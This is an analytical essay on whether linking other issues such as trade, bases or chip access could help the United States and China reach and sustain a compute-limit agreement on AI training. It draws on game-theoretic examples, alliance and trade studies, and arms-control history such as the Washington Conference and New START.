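A could in principle pay B to accept the limit, since any payment between 2 and 4 would leave both better off. But governments seldom sell security for cash, and the concession compensates B at a smaller loss to A, because B gains three for every one that A loses.

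If A offers x times the original concession, A gets 4 − x and B gets 3x − 2, so both gain when x is between 2/3 and 4. Negotiators call this range a zone of possible agreement. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) uses international cases to show that adding an issue can create or widen such a zone. Adding an issue can also shrink or destroy the zone, or simply help the stronger side take more.

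### How another issue can ruin a deal

The table treats each state as one person, but leaders must also satisfy people at home. Suppose country A would lose only 1 from the concession, but its president would lose 5 in support from legislators who oppose it. The president's total is then 4 − 5 = −1, and the package fails although the country would gain from it. An added issue can also bring in new supporters, so its effect depends on which groups it mobilises.

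A may also not know how much B would lose from the limit. Suppose the loss is either 2 or 4. If it is 2, a concession of just over 2/3 is enough, and A keeps about 3.3. If it is 4, A has to offer just over 4/3 and keeps about 2.7. B has reason to claim that the loss is 4 in either case. If A is more than 80% sure that the loss is 2, it does better on average by making the smaller offer, but the talks then fail if the loss is actually 4.

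B's own claims do little to settle the matter. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a result by economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that talk can convey more precise information when the two sides' interests are closer. Rivals therefore learn less from each other's claims, and each extra issue gives them another value to guess.

A may have to give up more once it has shown that it will make concessions on the second issue. If four other states demand the same concession, and each one loses A as much as the first, A gives up a total of 5 for a limit worth 4. B might also start new disputes to win concessions for dropping them, or take an eager offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for more.

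Finally, the concession may harm a third state. A and B together gain 4 from the package, but if the third state loses 6, the net result is a loss of 2. A and B would still want to sign. However, if the third state makes the chips or hosts the inspectors, it can wreck the agreement by refusing to cooperate.

### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Studies of signed treaties can't show whether linkage helps, because they leave out the talks that failed. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances in Europe and combined them with a database of alliances that states did form. The full collection goes back to 1815 and has 308 negotiations, 127 of which failed.

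Poast then compared negotiations that were similar in other ways, such as the size of the armies and the number of states, but differed in whether anyone had offered trade cooperation. Between 1860 and 1945, such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may not have recorded some offers made in talks that failed, and when Poast allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points.

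The evidence is thin, because only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when they already expected to agree, and matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record. In a later analysis covering 1815 to 1859, when many governments distrusted free trade, Poast found that trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample was very small. Linkage can help only if the other side values what it is offered.

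Military alliances, like compute agreements, concern a state's survival. But allies usually want each other to be strong, so a trade deal that enriches one helps the other. A trade deal between rivals may instead fund the weapons or data centres that the compute agreement is meant to guard against.

Farm trade negotiations offer more cases, though with lower stakes. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) covers 156 US–Japan and 114 US–EU negotiations from 1970 to 1999. Davis graded how firmly each one tied agriculture to industry or services. The strongest grade went mainly to the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986–94, in which governments had to accept or reject the whole package.

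With other factors held equal, a strong link raised the chance that Japan would make major cuts in farm protection by 70 percentage points, give or take 11. A strong threat of sanctions raised it by 38 points. Threats worked much better when Japan's ruling party was secure. A specific threat had a 15% chance of producing major cuts when the party held 40% of the seats in the lower house, and a 74% chance when it held 60%. The effect of a link did not depend on the party's strength.

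Davis attributes the difference to lobbying. Japanese manufacturers stood to gain from the Uruguay Round, so they pressed their government to make concessions on farming, and Japan ended its ban on rice imports. In talks among Pacific countries in 1998, governments could pick which parts to accept. Business stayed largely silent, and Japan refused any concession on fish.

The 70-point figure is less reliable than it looks because Davis counts each product as a separate case. The Uruguay Round alone supplies about 21 of the 156 Japanese cases, so anything else unusual about that round would look like an effect of linkage. The study also measures how much governments conceded once they were negotiating, which provides little evidence about whether linkage brings governments into negotiations.

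Japan and the United States were also allies, and the main opponents of a deal were farmers. The main opponents of a compute agreement would probably be defence officials, and export profits are less likely to win them over. Chip makers might support a package that opened new markets to them, but a strict limit on training would also reduce demand for their chips.

### Penalties for staying out

Agreements among many states also face free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes how this keeps climate agreements small. As more countries join, deeper cuts become worthwhile for the members as a group, but each member also gains more by leaving. In a simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs and reach a carbon price one-fifth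 of the efficient level.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. At low carbon prices, all or most regions joined even with a very low tariff, but at $100 per ton, some stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

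The table shows the American choice if the other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 per ton. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff adds $52.3 billion to the United States' incentive to join, but only $15.6 billion of this is harm that it avoids. The other $36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from the countries still outside. A chip embargo brings its members no such gain, because they lose the revenue from the chips they refuse to sell. They would therefore be more tempted than members of Nordhaus's climate club to stop enforcing the penalty.

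The model also assumes that outsiders never retaliate. That might hold for a small country facing a large club, but the United States and China would each probably retaliate against a penalty tariff. The model further assumes that countries weigh only economic gains and losses, but a government that thinks a compute limit threatens its survival would not sign the agreement to avoid a 4% tariff.

The best-known real agreement of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Brack, in a chapter on its trade rules, explains that the parties had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party was exempt if it could show that it was obeying the limits. The treaty took effect in 1989, and by 2009 every country had ratified it, according to the World Trade Organization.

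It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade rules, because the treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries had extra time to comply, and in 1990 the parties added a fund to help them with money and technology, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes. Manufacturers also developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, which made joining cheaper. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the trade rules. Some had mainly wanted more members, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

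Later data are consistent with this but show only a correlation. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified amendments to the protocol faster when they had liberalised trade.

The Montreal Protocol is a fairly good model for bringing smaller states into a compute agreement. Both deal with goods that few firms make, and a ban on trade with non-members keeps the restricted activity from moving to those countries. The protocol is a poor guide to how two military rivals could reach the first agreement, because no country's security depended on spray cans or refrigerators.

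### The Washington Conference

The closest precedent for a bargain between rival great powers is the Washington Conference of 1921–22. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. The three governments also had political disputes. Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902, and American officials feared that the alliance would encourage Japan to expand or even draw Britain into a war on Japan's side. They objected, too, to Japan's growing power in China.

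On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing a ten-year halt in the construction of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). He also listed more than 60 ships, built or under construction, that the American, British and Japanese navies should scrap. Their remaining fleets would be in the ratio 5:5:3.

Japan's naval experts insisted on 70% of the American tonnage. The final limits gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60%. A 70% ratio would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted 60% on two conditions. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, and the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their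 islands in the western Pacific.

The freeze on fortifications made the lower ratio safer for Japan. It covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, though not Hawaii or Singapore. Without a well-equipped base nearby, an American fleet would have had to fight thousands of kilometres from its main docks, so Japan needed fewer ships to defend itself. The United States gave up bases that Congress had shown little interest in funding. Like state A's concession in the example above, this one mattered much less to the giver than to the receiver.

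The delegates settled the other disputes in separate treaties:

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty | 13 December 1921 | United States, Britain, Japan, France | Respect for each other's Pacific islands, consultation in disputes, and an end to the Anglo-Japanese alliance |
| Shandong treaty | 4 February 1922 | China, Japan | Return to China of former German territory that Japan had occupied since 1914 |
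| Five-Power Treaty | 6 February 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Limits on capital ships and the freeze on Pacific fortifications |
| Nine-Power Treaty | 6 February 1922 | The same five, with China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal | Respect for China's independence and territory, and equal trading rights there |

Each part made another easier to accept. Britain could drop its alliance with Japan with less offence because the Four-Power Treaty, which included both countries, replaced it. The United States could more easily accept a strong Japanese navy and leave its own islands lightly defended once Japan had lost its British ally and promised to respect China.

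The conference also ran into most of the difficulties described earlier. American codebreakers partly solved the problem of hidden valuations by reading Japan's diplomatic cables. The cables showed that Tokyo would accept 60% as a last resort in return for limits on Pacific bases, so Hughes could hold out for that figure. The US Senate passed the naval treaty by 74 votes to 1, but it passed the Four-Power Treaty, which critics attacked as a new alliance, by only 67 to 27, with 63 votes needed. If the two had been a single treaty, opposition to the political terms could have defeated the naval limits.

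Some of the drawbacks fell on others. The Philippines, then an American colony, became harder to defend. Chinese delegates wanted control over China's tariffs and an end to foreigners' legal privileges, but got mostly promises of later talks.

This is one case, and all three governments had strong financial reasons to stop building warships, so they might have agreed on some limit anyway. But the cables are better evidence of cause than a statistical correlation, because they record the exchange Japan was willing to make. They suggest that the freeze on bases helped persuade Japan to accept the 60% ratio.

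Naval limits were easier to agree on than compute limits would be. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The parties were also more evenly matched, with Japan accepting 60% of American strength. By the figures given earlier, China has about 14% as many chips as the United States. Under a freeze at today's ratio, China would have to accept a much lower relative limit than Hughes asked Japan to accept. A more equal ratio would require the United States to give up most of its lead.

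### Bringing in the two leading states

China and the United States would need different inducements. China would value access to chips, but the United States would need something else in return, either the compute limit itself or a concession on another dispute.

Chips are an awkward reward because they would also shorten the recipient's breakout time. The United States could instead offer access to finished AI models that run in American data centres. That would give China no new training hardware, but would leave it dependent on a service the United States could switch off. A compromise would be to supply chips only to declared sites with the bandwidth limits described earlier.

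The freeze on bases in the Washington bargain made the naval limit less dangerous to the weaker side by reducing what the United States could do with its larger fleet. Negotiators of a compute limit could look for concessions with a similar effect. One might be a cap on chip production, which would stop the American lead in hardware from growing. Another might be a ban on using AI to attack the other side's nuclear command systems, though compliance would be very hard to check.

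Some advocates want middle powers, meaning influential states other than the two leading ones, to push those two into an agreement. Middle powers have some leverage because Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell to a leading state that stayed out. Even a small coalition of their governments could do that state serious damage.

A new embargo would hurt the United States more than China, however, because export controls already deny China many of these firms' products. Washington could respond by pressing each member separately. Taiwan and South Korea depend on it for their defence, and the Dutch lithography machines contain American parts. Supporters of a coalition propose heavy penalties for members who give in, but the other members would have to impose these while losing sales themselves.

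Adding more countries to a demand may not help by itself either. In Davis's Japanese data, a demand from several countries was 42 percentage points less likely to bring major liberalisation than one from the United States alone. A government that expects superintelligence within a few years might also accept huge trade losses to get it first. Middle powers seem better placed to support an agreement that the two leading states already want, for instance by hosting inspections, than to force them into one.

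### Bringing in everyone else

Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China. That is more than enough for developers to move prohibited training runs abroad. But most countries have no plans for such runs, so they would give up little by accepting a limit. In Nordhaus's model, small penalties work best in such cases.

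Existing security agreements also attract members by offering them help. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency supports peaceful uses of nuclear energy and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful uses of chemistry. The two bodies have 178 and 193 members respectively. A compute agreement could offer safe AI applications, for example in medicine or farming. But such help did not bring India, Pakistan or Israel into the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

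Robert Trager and a different group of colleagues proposed a trade penalty in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify whether each jurisdiction enforces agreed standards on civilian AI. Member states would then refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. Like the Montreal rules, this would make staying out expensive and discourage companies from moving to jurisdictions outside the agreement.

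The export rule would be easier to apply than the import rule because customs officers can identify an AI chip. As AI use spreads, almost any import, from a car to an insurance policy, could count as made with AI. A strict import rule could therefore become a general trade war with non-members, while a loose one would penalise hardly anyone.

The United States has already designed a system that uses chips as a reward. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, divided countries into close allies, arms-embargoed countries and a large middle group. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each middle-group country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States. The Trump administration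 dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed.

The article advised keeping some such tiers instead of bargaining with each country separately. The US government took months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and an Emirati company, and would struggle to negotiate dozens at once. It might ask for too little and give away an important technology in return for soybean purchases, or ask for so much that countries could turn to Chinese suppliers. A joint US–China agreement would reduce that last risk, because both main suppliers would apply the same terms.

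The doubled allowance also shows the risk of rewarding members with chips. A country that put all 100,000 H100-equivalents in one data centre could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Countries that receive the reward would have to accept the same inspections as the leading states.

An agreement can set different terms for different members. Iverson (2024) extends Nordhaus's club to two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In the model, only the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, but the club still achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, four and a half times what countries would achieve on their own. Partial compliance would achieve less under a compute limit, since a single prohibited run in a second-tier country could defeat the agreement's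 purpose. Second-tier countries could have lighter reporting duties and fewer costs, but they would need the same ceiling on training.

An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, for non-parties that obey the rules, could also help bring in Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. With the exemption, Taiwan could admit inspectors and keep its access to trade without signing the treaty.

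## Does linkage make an agreement last longer?

A state that signs a compute limit in return for better trade terms may still want to exceed it later. Enforcement linkage gives it another reason to comply, because it would also lose the trade terms if it cheated on compute. But if a breach of either agreement ends both, a trade dispute can end a compute limit that both sides still want.

### Borrowing enforcement from another issue

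Suppose two governments cooperate year after year under an agreement that no court can enforce. If one cheats, it makes a one-off gain, but the other then stops cooperating permanently. Cooperation holds if the future benefits that a government would lose by cheating exceed that gain.

Governments usually care less about future benefits than about present ones. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is what a benefit of 1 next year is worth today. A benefit of v every year, starting next year, is then worth

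v × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v × δ / (1 − δ)

When δ is 0.8, the future value is four times the yearly value. The table uses this multiple for a compute deal that is tempting to break and a trade deal that is not.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Yearly value | Future value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute deal alone | 12 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Trade deal alone | 2 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Both, if a breach of either ends both | 14 | 5 | 20 | Holds |

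On its own, the compute deal fails because a government that cheats gives up 8 to gain 12. Breaking the trade deal, by contrast, would lose a government 10 more than it gained. If the two deals are linked, a government that breaks either one loses both, so if it cheats at all, it does best to break both at once. It would then give up 20 to gain 14, so it does better to keep both deals.

The idea that linkage can help sustain an agreement comes from research on price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which firms that compete in several markets can more easily keep prices high. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied the idea to governments. In most versions of Spagnolo's model, two countries do best with a single "grand international agreement" on everything, because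 they can use surplus enforcement power from one issue on another that needs it. The model leaves out the cost of negotiating such an agreement and assumes that both sides have complete information.

Linking two agreements doesn't help if neither has a surplus to share. When the issues are similar and unconnected, linking them increases the temptation to cheat along with the punishment, as Conconi explains in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (2018). Two linked copies of the compute deal would have a combined gain from cheating of 24 and a future value of only 16, so both would still fail.

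Governments may also have used up the surplus already. In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) models governments that choose how demanding to make each agreement and go as far on each issue as they can enforce. Suppose the trade deal is so ambitious that the gain from cheating on it is 12, which equals its future value. Adding the compute deal brings the total gain from cheating to 24 and the total future value to only 20. The governments could make the compute limit enforceable by scaling trade back to a deal with a cheating gain of 6 and a yearly value of 2.6, which would bring the totals to 18 and 18.4. Limão concludes that when issues are independent, linkage increases cooperation on one issue but reduces it on the issue that is easier to enforce. In this example exporters would lose from the reduced trade, and they might campaign against the link.

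The sums also change if the issues affect each other. Limão and Spagnolo both find that tying two issues creates extra enforcement power when cheating on both at once brings less than the sum of the separate gains. With AI, it may well bring more, because smuggled chips are worth more to a state that also trains above the limit, and an AI lead is worth more to a state about to start a war. In the first table, the package fails if cheating on both at once adds more than 6 to that sum. Spagnolo points out that governments have to deter simultaneous cheating whether or not they tie the issues, so the tie does not cause this problem, but it offers less protection than the simple sums suggest.

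Linking the compute deal to another agreement does not remove the need for inspection. Suppose inspectors catch only half of all breaches of the compute deal, and a government that cheats keeps its gain even if caught. A government that breaks only the compute deal gains 12 and loses an average of 10 (half of the 20 it loses if caught), so it cheats. The chance of detection would have to exceed 60% to deter it.

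Finally, borrowed enforcement depends on patience. If δ is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the package's future value falls to 11.7 and the package fails. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry within a few years may care little about trade benefits after that. Finke raises a similar doubt about reputation, which would be the main reason to comply if the parties could not switch off each other's chips. A good reputation is most valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain.

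### How a tie spreads failure

Now suppose that each deal would hold without the other. The compute deal is worth 2 a year, and cheating on it gains 6. The trade deal is worth 3 a year, and cheating on it gains 8. The table shows what happens if the trade deal becomes less valuable, perhaps because one side finds other suppliers.

| Yearly value of trade deal | Separate agreements | Tied agreements |
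|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both hold | Both hold (future value 20, gain 14) |
| 1.75 | Compute holds, trade fails | Both hold (15, 14) |
| 1 | Compute holds, trade fails | Both fail (12, 14) |

If the trade deal's value falls slightly, the compute deal's surplus keeps the trade deal going. If the value falls below 1.5 a year, both deals end, although the compute deal would have lasted on its own.

The two governments might then want to revive the compute deal, since both still gain from it. But if they expect to do so, neither will believe the threat to end all the linked agreements, and linkage will deter less cheating. They could make the threat more credible by writing it into a treaty, but that would also make the compute deal harder to revive.

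A tie also exposes the limit to failures that have nothing to do with cheating on compute. Suppose the compute limit has a 5% risk of failing each year and the trade deal has a 15% risk. Without a tie, the limit has a 0.95^5, or 77%, chance of lasting five years. If the failure of either ends both and the risks are independent, the chance is (0.95 × 0.85)^5, or 34%. Two other arrangements are possible:

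| Arrangement | Yearly risk from compute | Yearly risk from trade | Chance that the limit lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 5% | none | 77% |
| Either failure ends both | 5% | 15% | 34% |
| Either failure ends both, but the tie halves each risk | 2.5% | 7.5% | 60% |
| Cheating on compute ends the trade deal, but not the reverse | 3% | none | 86% |

The lower risks in the last two rows are assumptions about how well the tie deters cheating. Even if a two-way tie removed all risk of the compute limit failing on its own, the limit would have only a 44% chance of lasting unless the trade deal also became more stable. The 34% figure would be somewhat higher if the two deals tended to fail in the same years.

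The one-way tie in the last row does best, but the compute limit can still depend on the trade deal. In the first table, the compute deal holds only because a party that cheats would also lose the trade deal. If the trade deal collapses for another reason, that deterrent disappears and the limit fails, regardless of the treaty's terms. A one-way tie therefore suits a compute limit that is already nearly strong enough to hold on its own.

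### Disputes that disrupted agreements without a clause

Arms control offers a test, because the parties were rivals and often had other quarrels. The table lists eight cases.

| Case | Tie to another issue | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | None in the text | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | The US Senate never voted on it |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium freeze in return for oil, reactors and better relations | US accusation of secret uranium enrichment | Oil deliveries stopped and the freeze ended |
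| Reykjavik package, 1986 | Missile cuts in return for limits on missile defence | US refusal of the limits | No deal until the Soviet Union split the package |
| Adapted CFE Treaty, 1999 | NATO ratification in return for Russian troop withdrawals | Russian troops stayed in Moldova and part of Georgia | The treaty never took effect |
| New START, 2010 | None in the text | War in Ukraine | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
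| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Other disputes deliberately left out | US objections to the deal's terms and gaps | The United States left in 2018 |
| US–China climate talks, 2022 | None | Visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House | China suspended the talks for some months |
| US–China arms-control talks, 2024 | None | US arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended the talks after one round |

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have initially limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its vote on the treaty.

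The SALT II treaty was already in trouble before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It needed 67 votes in the Senate, and days before the invasion ten members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had backed a report against it, while seven abstained. The Soviet government therefore had little reason to stay out of Afghanistan to save an agreement that might have failed anyway. The treaty was never ratified, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them, citing Soviet violations.

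Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) describes how domestic politics can link separate issues. A broken bargain at home can cause cooperation abroad to break down, and the reverse. Carter needed the votes of senators who judged the Soviet Union by its overall conduct, so the invasion of Afghanistan affected SALT II although no clause connected the two. A compute treaty would also need 67 Senate votes, so unrelated disputes could affect it in the same way.

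Inspections of nuclear forces under New START continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia and the United States both met the treaty's limits on time in 2018. But after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia refused to resume inspections, which had been paused for the pandemic. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases.

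Russia said it would still keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but the United States could no longer check this on site. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The parties had already used the one extension it allowed, and the war had made talks on a replacement very difficult.

Suspending inspections would weaken a compute limit more than a nuclear arms limit. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines after inspectors leave, but they cannot see what chips compute. Without access to a rival's data centres, a state would have little reason to trust its promise to stay below 10^24 FLOP.

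China has twice stopped talks with the United States over Taiwan. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China cancelled or suspended eight channels of cooperation, including climate talks. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to resume the climate talks that November. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had begun only the previous November.

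These cases show that China will make unrelated talks depend on Taiwan. They are weaker evidence that it would abandon a working compute limit, because it loses much less by suspending talks than by giving up a limit on a rival's AI. The United States has also linked Taiwan to other issues. In May 2026 Donald Trump called a $14 billion arms package for the island a "negotiating chip" with China (Drezner 2026, *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*). Drezner writes that most American governments since 1945 have preferred to negotiate each issue separately, and he thinks this is right where the existing institutions work.

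### Packages and preconditions

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine tests of Reagan's planned missile defence to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the package failed, including the parts the two sides were close to agreeing on.

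In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link for medium-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left over a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty's range limits.

Splitting the package clearly removed an obstacle, but the package may also have had some value. The talks at Reykjavik brought the two sides closer on medium-range missiles, and the Soviet leadership may have later separated those missiles from the package partly because it had come to fear missile defence less. The sequence of events therefore does not prove that a separate treaty was possible in 1986.

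Missile defence also affected the treaties on long-range weapons. Before signing START in 1991, the Soviet Union declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START. The United States withdrew in 2002, but Russia stayed in START until it expired in 2009. Russia's parliament had set a firmer condition for the follow-up treaty, START II, under which Russia would complete ratification only if the United States ratified agreements that upheld the ABM Treaty. The United States never did, and Russia renounced START II the day after the American withdrawal took effect. The 1991 statement had left Russia free to stay in START if it still thought the treaty worth keeping. START was also already in force, so Russia had more to lose by leaving it.

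The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. At a summit in 1999, its members signed an adapted version to replace limits designed for the two Cold War blocs. Russia also promised there to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close bases in Georgia. NATO governments then refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises.

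Russia closed most of its Georgian bases by late 2007, so the pressure may have had some effect. But it kept troops in Moldova and in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and denied that they had any legal connection with the treaty. NATO governments would not ratify the updated treaty, so the outdated original stayed in force. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, which ended inspections of its forces, and withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

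The condition gave Russia little reward for partial progress, because Russia could close a base and still be no nearer to the treaty it wanted. After Russia and Georgia went to war in 2008, full compliance became even less likely, yet NATO governments could not easily drop the condition without seeming to accept the Russian presence. If the parties to a compute agreement made its renewal depend on a territorial settlement, they could reach the same deadlock while improving algorithms made the old limit obsolete.

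### A broad deal and a narrow one

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, two nuclear reactors less suited to making weapons, and steps towards normal relations. International inspectors monitored the freeze, which lasted eight years.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

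Stopping the oil deliveries was the kind of punishment that pooled enforcement requires, but it came too late to deter the enrichment and removed a reason for North Korea to keep the plutonium freeze. Continuing the deliveries might have preserved the freeze, but it would have rewarded a government that had cheated. The deal had also lost much of its value to North Korea by then, because the reactors were years behind schedule. Workers poured the first foundation concrete only in August 2002, although the target date for finishing the reactors was 2003.

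By contrast, the 2015 deal with Iran exchanged limits on the country's nuclear programme for relief from nuclear-related sanctions, and left out its missile development and its support for armed groups abroad. A broader deal would have required Iran and the United States to agree on issues where they were much further apart.

The narrow scope helped the parties reach a deal but did not protect it from the disputes it left out. When Trump withdrew in May 2018, he cited Iran's missiles and regional conduct, as well as the expiry dates of some nuclear limits. Iran was complying with the deal, but that did not prevent the withdrawal. The deal's opponents in Washington judged it by how well it handled Iran as a whole, much as senators had judged SALT II.

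A broader agreement might have satisfied some of these critics, or it might never have been reached. The North Korean and Iranian deals each ended after a new American president who disliked the deal took office. A compute agreement could face the same danger, whatever its scope.

### Evidence from alliances

The cases suggest that ties to other disputes shorten agreements, but the best statistical evidence suggests that they make agreements last longer. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) studied 304 alliances between two states, formed from 1816 to 1989. Of these, 105 ended because a member broke the terms and 75 because the members negotiated new ones. The others ran their course, ended when a member lost its independence, were replaced by an alliance with the same main duties, or were still in force in 2001.

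About 47% of the alliances included promises on other matters, such as economic cooperation, borders or the rights of minorities. With other factors held equal, these promises lowered the risk of a violation at any given time by 62%. If an alliance without them had a 10% risk each year, it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years without a violation. With them, the yearly risk would be 3.8% and the chance would be 82%. Leeds and Savun drew the same conclusion about linkage in *Terminating Alliances*, the 2007 published version.

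The finding is about alliances whose members promised each other extra benefits, so a government that broke the alliance had more to lose. In most of the arms-control cases, by contrast, the other issue was a dispute that could flare up at any time. The alliance treaties also did not necessarily say that the rest would end if one promise failed. The evidence therefore gives some support to tying a compute limit to trade or technology that both sides value, and much less to making it depend on peace in a disputed territory.

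Alliances that also required close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in violation, and Leeds and Savun had no clear explanation for this. The risk that an alliance would end early, through violation or renegotiation, was 88% higher when either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10% since the alliance began. AI could shift power between the parties to a compute agreement by more than that, which would strain the agreement even if it were linked to a valuable trade deal.

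Leeds and Savun were not mainly testing linkage. In *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (2013), Poast observed that scholars had little direct evidence that linkage keeps states committed. In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast looked for such evidence among buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Allies are often reluctant to defend buffer states because they are so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than those with other arrangements. They were also attacked, invaded and occupied less often.

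This is a demanding test, since the allies had strong reasons to abandon their promises. But governments may have offered trade mainly to the buffer states they already cared about most, which they would have been more likely to defend anyway.

The same selection problem affects all comparisons of linked and unlinked agreements and can bias them in either direction. Suppose that without linkage, 10% of easy agreements and 60% of hard ones fail within five years, and there are equal numbers of each. The table compares two ways governments might choose which agreements to link.

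| Governments link | True effect of linkage | Linked agreements that fail | Unlinked agreements that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of hard and 20% of easy agreements | Cuts failures by a quarter | 37.5% | 20% |
| 20% of hard and 80% of easy agreements | None | 20% | 50% |

In the first row, linkage helps every agreement that has it but looks harmful. This may be true of arms control, where governments use linkage in hard disputes because they have few other ways to settle them. In the second row, linkage has no effect but seems to cut failures by 60%, about as much as Leeds and Savun found. Friendly allies may add trade and border provisions because they already expect the alliance to last. Leeds and Savun control for democracy and for changes in power and threat, but they do not directly measure how much the allies trusted each other.

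Historians' choice of cases adds a further bias, because disputes that wreck treaties attract more attention than disputes that don't. In May 1972 the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using to deliver supplies. Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow two weeks later, where they signed the ABM Treaty and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. Cases like this, and New START's survival after Russia seized Crimea, show that governments can keep an agreement separate from a serious conflict when they value it enough.

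Keeping the texts separate does not remove the risk entirely. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) notes that scholars disagreed about whether leaving one treaty harms cooperation elsewhere. Using all the treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt found that the other members of an abandoned treaty later ratified fewer agreements with the state that had left. If one in ten failures of the trade deal in the earlier example brought down the compute limit even without a formal tie, the limit's chance of lasting five years would be 72% rather than 77%.

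## Which disputes could be tied to a US–China compute agreement today?

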